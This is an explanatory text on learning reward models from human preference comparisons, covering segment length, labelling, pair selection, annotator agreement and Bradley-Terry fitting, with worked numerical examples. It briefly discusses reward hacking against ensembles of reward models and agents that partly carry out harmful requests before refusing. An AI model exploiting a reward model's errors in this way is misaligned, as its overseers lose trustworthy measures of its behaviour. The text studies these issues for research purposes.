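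Assmus and colleagues also compared how their method and three that use whole episodes performed as episodes got longer. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, their method improved and the other three got worse. On HalfCheetah, two of the whole-episode methods got worse and one held steady. On Ant, however, one of the whole-episode methods also improved. The algorithms differ in more than clip length, so using segments may not account for all of the advantage.

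### Why yes-or-no answers favour short segments

There is a further argument for short segments when each answer is a simple yes or no. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, cut an episode of H steps into m equal segments and suppose that a person gives each a thumbs up or down. The chance of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. They prove that the reward lost during learning can grow with

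exp(H · r_max / (2m)),

where r_max is the largest reward a step can earn. For a 60-step crossing with at most one point per step, this factor is about ten trillion if the person judges the whole episode. With 20 segments of three steps, it is 4.5. The other factors in the result change far more slowly, and a second proof shows that no algorithm can avoid the exponential one in the worst case.

The reason is that the logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends. A long run with a high total gets a thumbs up almost every time, and so does a slightly better one, so the algorithm can't tell them apart. Short segments have smaller totals and fall on the steep part of the curve. If the person reports the total itself, the number of segments hardly matters. Du and colleagues did not study comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry model applies the same curve to the difference between two partial returns,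 so long segments of very unequal quality should cause the same problem.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the result to tasks with too many states to list. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut and find that segments of equal length give the best guarantee. They assume that people judge segments equally well wherever the cuts fall. In practice, people may find it easier to judge a car's whole turn at a junction than its two halves separately, so a designer might reasonably accept uneven lengths to keep the turn in one segment.

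### Segments that start in different places

Wilson and colleagues started both clips from the same state, which makes the comparison fair but requires a simulator that can return to any chosen state. Christiano and colleagues did not assume such a simulator, so their segments generally began in different states. For the robot, one clip might start a metre from the far wall and the other beside the door. A labeller could prefer the first because the robot has nearly arrived, even though it drove no better during the clip.

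The 2017 instructions were meant to prevent this. Contractors were told to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the agent had got there, how many lives it had left and which level it had reached. A clip counted as bad if it showed an Atari agent dying, but as average if the agent was already dead when the clip began. The resulting labels were good enough to train policies on most tasks, although the study did not measure how closely contractors followed the rules.

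### Episode endings that give away the task

Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, which can teach the policy to stay upright even if the labels contain nothing about falling. If the reward model gives almost every step a positive score, a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps collects much more reward than one that falls after 50. The same effect can be harmful. The room-crossing episode ends when the robot reaches the far wall, so positive scores would encourage the robot to delay reaching it, and negative scores would encourage it to hurry even if it hit things on the way.

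Christiano and colleagues wanted to know what an agent could learn from the labels alone, so they removed these endings. In the robotics tasks, they let the episode continue after a fall and replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game, which turned the game into one continuous episode. They also blacked out the on-screen score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Someone who only wants a working robot may find such hints useful, but should check whether they encourage or discourage the intended behavior.

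Segments that end early can also be useful in comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) collected people's preferences between segments of three actions in a simulated delivery task. In 72 of 500 pairs, one segment reached the end of the task in fewer than three actions. Earlier research on this task had found such pairs essential for learning a reward if people choose by partial return. This is probably because segments of equal length give no evidence of whether an extra step is good or bad in itself.

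### The case for whole trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used complete runs in their reward repair experiments, although these lasted from 100 steps on the tomato grid to 5,760 in the diabetes simulation. Their labellers were simulated, and earlier research had found that regret predicts people's choices between segments better than partial return does. A program that labels segments by partial return therefore gives answers that people would not give, and calculating regret in these simulations would have required an extremely large amount of computation. They argue that, with complete runs that begin and end in the same state, a program can use the sum of rewards and still give realistic answers. They accept that complete runs make credit assignment harder and suspect that this caused some of the noise in their results.

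This argument is about how to run an experiment without people, and it does not make long runs quicker to watch. But part of it also applies to people. A labeller who sees a complete run does not have to guess how it ends, and some faults are hard to see in anything shorter. For example, a two-second clip of the self-driving cars blocking the on-ramp would show fast traffic and some cars waiting to merge, which looks normal. Long runs are also more practical when a labeller can take them in at a glance, as a doctor might with a chart of a patient's glucose.

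### Responses, sentences and phrases

Labellers usually compare whole responses from language models, which suits them because they can read a complete answer. This is less helpful in training, where one score has to cover hundreds of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that the model produces one at a time.

Single tokens are too small to score separately. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 includes fragments such as "Brit" and "redd", whose contribution depends on what comes next. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score phrases instead. They start a new phrase wherever a language model is very uncertain about the next token, because tokens inside a phrase are easier to predict than the first token of a new one. People still compare whole responses. The reward model scores each phrase, and fitting adjusts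 the model so that the average score tends to be higher in the response people preferred. When training the policy, they divide each phrase's score equally among its tokens. Policies trained this way did well on three standard tests against policies trained on whole-response or single-token rewards.

Averaging scores instead of adding them matters for responses because they vary in length, and a sum of mostly positive scores would favour the longer one. Robot segments usually have equal lengths, so both methods rank them the same way.

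This method assigns a reward to each phrase, while people still compare whole responses. People could instead compare the smaller pieces, but the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such data are difficult to obtain. It suggests rating each piece separately, for example by how much misinformation it contains, and training the reward model to predict the ratings.

Assmus and colleagues compared sentences, using a toxicity classifier to label them. They took continuations written by GPT-J, an older language model, split them into sentences and paired the sentences at random, even across different prompts. A sentence was labelled as preferred if its toxicity score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's. As they lengthened the continuations from 64 to 256 tokens, training on sentences reduced toxicity faster, while two methods that compared whole continuations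 reduced it more slowly. Toxicity is an easy case because one can usually recognise an insult without reading the sentences around it, but whether the fourth sentence of a proof is correct depends on the first three. Step-DPO, a 2024 method for comparing single steps of reasoning, therefore requires both steps to continue from the same point.

### Runs of an agent

An *agent* built on a language model searches, runs programs and calls other tools over many turns, so it has the same problem of long episodes as the robot. A judge who sees only the final message can miss serious faults, such as a message that contradicts what a tool returned, or a refusal that came only after the agent had done part of a harmful request.

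*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which judges compare complete runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and tools, and runs last from 2 to 64 turns, averaging 10.6. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs using written criteria. Their agreement was 0.86 on safety refusals and 0.71 on complex planning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people can compare runs of this kind fairly consistently. Reward models and language models acting as judges became much less accurate on long runs. Anyone replacing human labellers with a model should therefore check its accuracy on runs as long as the ones it will judge.

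Rewarding each step avoids having to judge a full episode at once, but step scores can work poorly when used directly as rewards. *PAIR* (2026) estimates from a language model's internal activity whether each step of an agent's run is correct. Using these estimates without adjustment worked poorly with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The attempts received similar scores, and the differences GRPO needs soon became very small.

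*Choosing Before Acting* (2026) compares single choices. It stops a recorded run partway and compares the tool the agent used next with a plausible alternative. Both options start from the same state, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. A language model predicts a short continuation of each and judges whether it would complete the task, and the method repeats the comparison several times. The model doesn't have to judge a long run, but the method never executes the predicted continuations. If the model wrongly predicts that a search will find the right file, repeating the comparison may only produce the same mistake.

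## Collecting judgements and recording them as preference labels

After the selection program pairs segments A and B, a person compares them. In the 2017 experiments, the labeller saw two clips on a screen and answered with the arrow keys, pressing left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". The main instruction was to "select the one in which better things happen", judging only what the clips showed. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues also had contractors play the game for five minutes beforehand, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about.

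Contractors received instructions for each task, some of them very specific. For the Hopper, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, and consider its height only when the clips were nearly tied. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, they had to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout to one in which it was close for part of the time and far away for the rest. Whoever wrote these rules already had a good idea of the right reward function. These experiments therefore test whether comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already worked out, which is easier than conveying a vague one.

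The database stores the answer, μ, as two numbers that divide one unit of preference between the segments:

| Answer | Stored label μ |
|---|---|
| First segment better | (1, 0) |
| Second segment better | (0, 1) |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Can't tell | none, and the program discards the pair |

The labeller prefers B, so the program stores (A, B, (0, 1)), a label that favours weights with w₂ below −2w₁. A tie would constrain the weights more precisely, because fitting would push the two partial returns, 3w₁ + w₂ and w₁, towards equality. They are equal only if w₂ = −2w₁, which means that the penalty for one bump exactly cancels the reward for two metres.

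Unlike a tie, a "can't tell" label doesn't mean that the two segments are equally good. In the 2017 pendulum task, contractors could expect many ties in which both pendulums had fallen over, and many "can't tells" in which a pendulum was off the edge of the screen. Two fallen pendulums are equally bad, but contractors can't judge a pendulum they can't see. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common. If nearly every label were a tie, a reward model could fit the data by giving everything the same score.

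Some papers do not separate ties from pairs that the labeller cannot compare. *SENIOR* stores (0.5, 0.5) for pairs that the labeller cannot compare, so its reward model is trained to treat them as equally good. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) discards pairs that are too similar to compare, many of which could have been ties. Anyone who reuses a set of labels should check what its middle option meant.

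The 2017 labels were cheap because each answer took only three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

The labeller could instead give each clip a mark out of ten, which would also show how much better B was. But Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. One reason is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator's average rating on a five-point scale was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One annotator gave the extreme ratings, 1 and 5, to 10 per cent of items and another gave them to 81 per cent. Comparisons avoid the scale, but they improved agreement only modestly in this study.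 The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings.

Comparisons can also be quicker. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while scoring against an expert-written rubric took 4.73 minutes. The comparisons were better at recovering quality differences that the researchers had built into the texts. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found comparisons faster and more consistent, though with only eight participants.

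AI models that act as judges show a similar pattern. For two specific traits of the advice, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about seven calls per response when the judge scores responses separately, but only 1.6 when it compares them. Separate scores for overall quality were more reliable to begin with, so the advantage of comparing depends on what the judge is asked.

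In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons have an advantage even when the scores are perfect. They trained a reward model to predict the true total reward of each segment. No people took part, so human inconsistency played no role. For the simulated robots, comparisons still worked much better than scores. The researchers' explanation is that the size of the rewards varied a lot, which makes totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the right order. In the Atari games, they had already reduced rewards to roughly their sign, which removes that difficulty. There the two methods gave quite different results from game to game, and neither was consistently better.

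### Choosing which pairs to show

The simplest way to choose pairs is at random. The 2017 system instead trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and looked for pairs on which they disagreed. Suppose three models of the room-crossing robot all have w₁ = 1, but w₂ is −1, −2 and −3. They give segment A partial returns of 2, 1 and 0, and all give segment B a partial return of 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, their predicted probabilities that the labeller will prefer A are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. A label for this pair would help to determine w₂, the weight on bumps. All three models give a probability of 0.95 that the labeller will prefer a clean three-metre drive to standing still, so a label for that pair would not help to distinguish between them.

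The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those with the highest variance in the predictions. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Later results are also mixed. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing by disagreement beat random choice for a simulated four-legged robot, even though the chosen pairs produced more ties.

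The labeller in that test was a program that recognised every tie correctly, and people may find such pairs much harder to judge. Mu and colleagues checked this with human labellers and a simulated walking robot. When a program chose pairs by disagreement, the labellers could state a preference for only 53 per cent of them, and 67 per cent of those preferences matched the task's written reward. With CLARIFY's selection method, the figures were 63 and 87 per cent. The average return of the resulting policies was also higher, at 421 compared with 266, although this comes from three runs with 100 labels each.

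CLARIFY trains a network to map each segment to a point in an abstract space. Training pushes apart segments that labellers could tell apart and pulls together those they could not. CLARIFY then favours new pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and uses disagreement to choose among the pairs that remain. When the researchers chose pairs only by how likely they were to get clear answers, the success rate on a dial-turning task fell from 77.5 to 61.3 per cent, probably because the chosen pairs were too similar to one another.

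SENIOR selects pairs of segments with visibly different movement. It first favours segments in which a robot arm moves a lot, then pairs in which the main directions of movement differ. Together with a bonus for exploring states like those that labellers preferred, this gave an average success rate of 97 per cent on six simulated tasks, compared with 70 per cent for the best rival. The selection method also helped without the bonus. However, a program supplied the labels, and a program can compare any two segments with equal ease, so the gain can't have come from easier comparisons. Perhaps the labels covered more useful movements. The experiment can't show whether people find these pairs easier to compare.

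Other recent work finds little benefit in careful selection. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs and concludes that the amount of behaviour in each query matters more. With crowd-sourced human labels, none of the selection methods in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) beat random choice, though no method learned to predict those labels well.

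In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues got a similar result for language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using labels supplied entirely by AI judges. Their program chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large predicted difference. This brought no consistent improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. Selection did prevent some collapses in performance, most clearly for Gemma-2B, an older model. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its average score on standard tests fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With selected pairs, it barely fell. The differences were far smaller for stronger models. Where labels are this cheap, random choice is a sensible default. Selection is more likely to be worthwhile when an expert's time is the main cost.

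A selection program should also distinguish pairs that the reward models haven't learned to predict from pairs that are toss-ups for people. If one model predicts a preference with probability 0.05 and another with 0.95, a label will show which model is closer. If both predict 0.5, a label may record little more than chance. *AERO* (2026), a method for language models, therefore leaves out pairs that look like toss-ups, which it defines as those with predicted probabilities between about 0.29 and 0.71.

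The program must also decide when to request labels. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their labels on segments from an untrained policy, then requested labels less and less often. Lee and colleagues compared falling, rising and constant rates with the same total number of labels and found no big difference in most tasks.

### Mistakes and disagreements

People do not always give the same preference when asked twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6 per cent, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the "much better" labels to test their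 models. In Mu and colleagues' work with robots, labellers likewise gave fewer clear answers and made more errors as the gap in return between two segments narrowed.

Counting errors in this way assumes the written reward is right. *CLARIFY* treats a label as wrong if it contradicts that reward, but people may have good reason to disagree with it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed labellers each segment's true return above the clip, as a guide for close calls. In one kind of comparison, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return, because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

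Two careful people can also disagree because they want different things. One owner may want the robot to cross the room quickly, while another cares more about the chairs. Checking their labels for mistakes will not resolve this. A single reward model fitted to everyone's labels can neglect a minority, so Kim and colleagues sort people into a few groups with similar preferences and train a reward model and a policy for each group. A manufacturer then has a few policies to test for safety, instead of one for every customer.

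It is hard to tell from the labels alone why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that if labellers have to pick one response, ties can look like differences in taste. If everyone thinks two responses are equally good and picks one at random, the votes will split about evenly, just as they would if half the people strongly preferred one response and half strongly preferred the other.

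Offering a tie option helps, but people differ in how often they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent, and those who used more ties agreed less with the group. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63 per cent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both people preferred one answer, their Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

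### Simulated labellers

Testing a method can take many runs with thousands of labels each, so researchers usually replace people with a program that compares segments using the true reward. The simplest program always chooses the segment with the higher partial return. Suppose the robot's true reward is one point per metre minus three per bump. Segment A earns 1, −2 and 1 over its three steps, a total of 0, and segment B earns 1, 0 and 0, a total of 1, so the program chooses B. Real people are less reliable, and Lee and colleagues designed five variants of the program to imitate their faults.

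| Labeller | Rule | Answer to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | chooses the higher total | B |
| Random | usually chooses the higher total, less reliably when the totals are close | B with probability 0.73 |
| Short-sighted | gives recent steps more weight, here 0.81, 0.9 and 1 | B, by 0.81 to 0.01 |
| Mistaken | reverses the perfect answer 10 per cent of the time | B with probability 0.9 |
| Skipping | gives no answer if both totals are below a minimum | no answer if the minimum is above 1 |
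| Equal | calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | tie if the threshold is above 1 |

The random labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model with an extra number β, which controls its reliability:

P(B preferred) = exp(β · total of B) / [exp(β · total of A) + exp(β · total of B)].

At β = 0 the labeller picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows the probability that it picks the better one approaches 1. The table uses β = 1, as Lee and colleagues did.

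The two leading methods of the time coped fairly well with skipped pairs and ties. On the four-legged robot, both kinds of answer even led to better policies than perfect labels did, perhaps because a perfect labeller names a winner however small the difference. Wrong labels did much more damage, and the methods often performed poorly with the random and mistaken labellers. SENIOR's success rate also fell sharply when 10 per cent of its labels were wrong. (One can allow for some random answers when fitting the reward model.)

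In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human labels were usually somewhat less useful than simulated ones. For the simulated robots, a human label was worth between half and one simulated label, except on Ant, where human labels did better. In most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched a run with 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. The researchers suggest that the shortfall may come from labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, or contractors working at uneven rates, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations. On the driving game Enduro, human labels did better than simulated ones because people rewarded progress towards passing a car, while the game gives points only for passing it. Each result with human labels came from a single run,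 so small differences are weak evidence.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar gap after training policies on seven sets of robot data, once with a program's labels and once with people's. The average score was 78.6 with the program's labels and 75.5 with people's. Most of the drop came from a two-legged walker, whose score on one set fell from 108.1 to 90.8, while the others improved or hardly changed. Simulated labels are therefore good enough for comparing many designs quickly, but a method that will depend on people's labels should be tested with them on the task in question.

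### Rankings and strength of preference

Reading two long responses takes much longer than watching two short clips, so developers of language models try to get more labels from each reading. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes how labellers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A program then splits the ranking into pairs. K responses make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four gives six labels and a ranking of nine gives 36.

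These labels are not independent. If a labeller ranks P above Q and Q above R, the program also records P above R, whether or not the labeller would have preferred P when shown only those two. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Each response appeared in K − 1 pairs, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch solved the problem. It also saved computing, since the reward model had to score each response only once.

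Researchers can also ask how strong the preference is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had over 6,400 people judge more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Annotators chose a whole number from −3 (the first response was much better) to 3 (the second was much better), excluding 0. They could also declare both responses invalid, and had to justify their choice in a sentence or two.

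Three to five people judged each pair. A program kept the three judgements that were closest together. If even those were more than two points apart, it discarded the pair. Otherwise, it rounded their average to get the final label. For example, if the judgements were 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, it kept 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67, so the label was 2. If the average rounded to 0, the pair counted as a tie and was not used to train the reward model.

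Strength scales have some of the same problems as scoring. In data from Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, annotators from one supplier mostly chose "better", while those from another, who worked on languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". The team suspects that the annotators were trained differently, but the second group's prompts may also have been easier. A "slightly better" from one supplier may mean the same as a "better" from the other.

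### How well people agree about text

Early figures for agreement on preference labels varied widely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers and their hired labellers chose the same response 38 per cent of the time for sentiment and 46 per cent for summaries, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. In 2022, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group that had not produced training data agreed 77.3 per cent of the time.

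In recent papers, how often people agree depends heavily on the question. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, people agreed on 78.1 per cent of preferences. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), they agreed only 56 per cent of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89, but that figure excludes outlying answers and the pairs with the most disagreement. The weighting also treats small differences in preference strength as minor disagreements.

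A high agreement rate can be mostly due to chance. PrivacyAlign's annotators also marked whether a response left out something it should have included. They agreed 75.8 per cent of the time, but they marked only 16.5 per cent of responses. Two people who each marked that share at random would agree with probability 0.165² + 0.835² ≈ 0.72. The annotators' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.12.

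High agreement does not make labels correct, because people can share a bias. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that someone who can't follow a piece of code may judge it by its style, and that a reader can easily miss one false statement among many. Length can also mislead, since a long answer tends to look thorough. People may also favour whichever response comes first, and shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring one model. HelpSteer3-Preference showed little sign of this bias, with an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

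Labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The labellers also had to guess what each prompt's writer wanted.

### Labels from AI models

An AI model can answer the same questions faster and more cheaply than people can. GPT-4 labelled the 2023 datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues consider this better than poor human labelling but point to GPT-4's bias towards its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. A reward model trained on such labels can learn the same bias.

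Researchers usually check an AI labeller against the majority vote of several people. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of conversations with people who have dementia, the AI's labels matched the majority of three annotators on 81.3 per cent of pairs. For the persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the AI matched the majority on 72 per cent, while individuals agreed with each other on 56 per cent. The 72 and 56 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote evens out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's answer. A fairer test leaves out one person and compares both that person and the AI with everyone else. In 84.1 per cent of such comparisons, the AI agreed with the others at least as often as the person left out did.

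Matching the majority is a good result for a question of taste, where the developer wants to know the majority's opinion. For code or medical advice, an AI labeller could match the majority by making the same mistakes, such as preferring a fluent answer to a correct one. Checking the labeller on these subjects requires some pairs for which an expert has established the right answer.

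## Fitting the reward model to the labels

The database now holds the triple (A, B, (0, 1)), which a fitting procedure uses to update w₁ and w₂. The reward model predicts which segment the labeller will choose, and the procedure adjusts the weights to bring these predictions closer to the labels. This is ordinary supervised learning, with pairs of segments as inputs and labels as the correct outputs.

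### From partial returns to a probability

To make a prediction, add up r̂ over the steps of each segment and put the two partial returns, R_A and R_B, into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

A ≻ B means that the labeller prefers A. The right-hand side is the logistic function of R_A − R_B. If the partial returns are equal, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if R_A is higher by 1, 0.88 if it is higher by 2 and 0.993 if it is higher by 5. The prediction depends only on the difference, so partial returns of 103 and 101 give the same probability as 3 and 1.

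Christiano and colleagues did not discount later steps within a clip. They note that this amounts to assuming that people don't care when in the clip something happens. (Other preference models replace the summed reward with regret.)

They compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 2 in partial return corresponds to about 347 points. Elo ratings also change more after a surprising result than after an expected one, and the reward model's weights likewise change more after a surprising label.

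Unlike a chess player, who plays many games, most segments appear in only one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a chatbot league table that rated 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. Rating N separate items takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but reward modelling often has only N/2 because each response appears once.

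It still works because the reward model calculates each segment's rating from what the segment contains, rather than keeping a separate rating for each one. A sports analyst might rate a new team from its line-up in the same way. The robot's reward model has two weights however many segments there are, and every label helps to set them.

### One step of fitting

The measure of misfit is the *cross-entropy loss*,

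loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ₂ ln P(σ² ≻ σ¹)],

where the sum runs over all the triples in the database, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two numbers in the label. If the labeller chose a segment, one term is zero, and the other is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a tie, both terms count by half, and the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.5.

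Suppose the robot's reward model starts at w = (1, 0), so each metre adds 1 to the reward and bumps have no effect. The partial returns of A and B are 3 and 1, which gives P(A ≻ B) = 0.881. The labeller preferred B, which the model gave a probability of 0.119, so the loss is −ln 0.119 = 2.127.

The *gradient* shows how fast the loss rises with each weight. Segment A contains two more metres and one more bump than segment B, and the gradient is that difference multiplied by the probability the model gave to the wrong answer:

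gradient = 0.881 · (2, 1) = (1.762, 0.881).

To reduce the loss, the procedure moves the weights in the opposite direction. A step of size 0.5 subtracts half the gradient, and a second step does the same with the gradient at the new weights:

| | w₁ (metres) | w₂ (bumps) | R_A | R_B | P(A ≻ B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| After one step | 0.119 | −0.440 | −0.083 | 0.119 | 0.450 | 0.597 |
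| After two steps | −0.330 | −0.665 | −1.657 | −0.330 | 0.210 | 0.235 |

After one step, the model predicts the right answer and has learned a penalty for bumps that nobody specified. But the weight on metres has fallen twice as far as the weight on bumps, because the segments differ by two metres and only one bump. After two steps, the weight on metres is negative, so a policy trained on that reward would learn to stand still.

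The label doesn't rule this out, because the labeller may have disliked the bump or may prefer a robot that moves less. If the labeller also prefers a three-metre drive without a bump to standing still, w₁ must be positive. Together, the two labels imply that a bump reduces the reward by more than two metres of driving adds, but the reduction could equal the reward for three metres or thirty.

### From a label on a clip to rewards for steps

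Because the partial return is a plain sum, the loss has the same gradient with respect to the reward of every step in a segment. At the start of the fit, this gradient has a magnitude of 0.881, and training lowers the reward of each step in A and raises the reward of each step in B. If every step had its own independent reward, the reward for each of the two clean metres in A would fall as much as the reward for the bump.

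The shared weights prevent this. The first step of A and the first step of B are both a clean metre, so their effects on the weights cancel out. After one round of fitting, a clean metre gets a reward of 0.119, a metre with a bump gets −0.321 and a turn gets 0. The lowest reward in segment A is now on the step where the robot hit the chair. Shared parameters in a neural network have the same effect, though it is harder to see.

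### What the 2017 system added

Christiano and colleagues changed the basic recipe in several ways that had helped in early experiments. One change was *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Without it, no weights fit the robot's two labels best, because multiplying a good pair of weights by ten always makes both predictions more confident and reduces the loss. Adding 0.05 · (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss gives a single best answer, w = (0.53, −2.28), with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.83 for the labeller's two choices. One bump then cancels the reward from 4.3 metres, though this figure comes from the penalty as much as from the labels.

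The researchers held out a fraction 1/e of the labels, about 37 per cent, when training each reward model. The program adjusted the strength of the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. A higher ratio means that the model is memorising its training labels, so the penalty should rise, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is preventing the model from learning as much as it could. The researchers also used *dropout* on some tasks, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training.

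They usually trained three reward models and averaged their outputs. Each model had its own training set, made by drawing as many triples as the database held, with replacement, so some triples appeared several times and others not at all. On average, this leaves out about 1/e of the triples, which is presumably where the held-out fraction came from. Averaging reduces errors peculiar to one model, and they used the disagreement between models to guide the choice of pairs.

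Before averaging, the program rescaled each model's output to the same mean and spread. Comparisons don't fix the zero point or the scale of the rewards, so without this step a model with larger outputs would dominate the average. The rescaling also gave the reinforcement learning algorithm rewards of a predictable size, with a standard deviation of 1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for the Atari games.

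The last change allows for careless answers. In the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between two segments grows. In reality, someone can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answers at random, which replaces P with

0.9P + 0.05.

For the first step of the robot's fit, the probability of the labeller's choice rises from 0.119 to 0.157, and the loss falls from 2.127 to 1.850. Since no probability can now be below 0.05, the loss on a single label can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

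The effect on the gradient is larger. Suppose a labeller presses the wrong key on a pair whose partial returns differ by 10. In the plain formula, the loss on this label is 10, and the size of the gradient with respect to the gap is close to its maximum of 1. With the allowance, the loss is 3.0 and the gradient shrinks to about 0.0008, so the label has almost no effect on the fit. The drawback is that a correct label also has almost no effect if the reward model strongly favours the wrong segment, which makes it risky to start fitting from weights that are already extreme.

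The published tests don't show how much each change contributed. When the researchers removed the ensemble, they also switched to choosing pairs at random, so the result combines the effects of both changes. They did not report a test without the allowance for random answers.

The reward models were small networks. The one for the simulated robots had two layers of 64 units. The one for the Atari games had four image-processing layers and a layer of 64 units. The Atari model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would still influence it as the total grew.

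### Ensembles of large models

Training several complete copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute, so many newer ensembles share one pretrained network and train only a small output network for each member. The average of the members' outputs serves as the reward, and their standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such designs, found that the size and initialization of the underlying model mattered most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models and could have done better with one already trained for reward modelling.

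Ensemble members that share a network also make some of the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, which they attributed partly to the members' common origin. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were more robust to optimisation, but their members still had some failures in common. Agreement among the members is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

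### Reward models for language

A reward model for a chatbot usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The new layer calculates this number from the network's internal state at the last token of the response, when the network has read the prompt and the whole response. Like the robot's r̂, the number is a weighted sum, but of thousands of quantities that the network computes rather than of metres and bumps.

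The loss is the same as before. As Lambert writes it, for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r to the prompt x,

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where σ is the logistic function. There is nothing to add up, because the model gives one score to the whole response.

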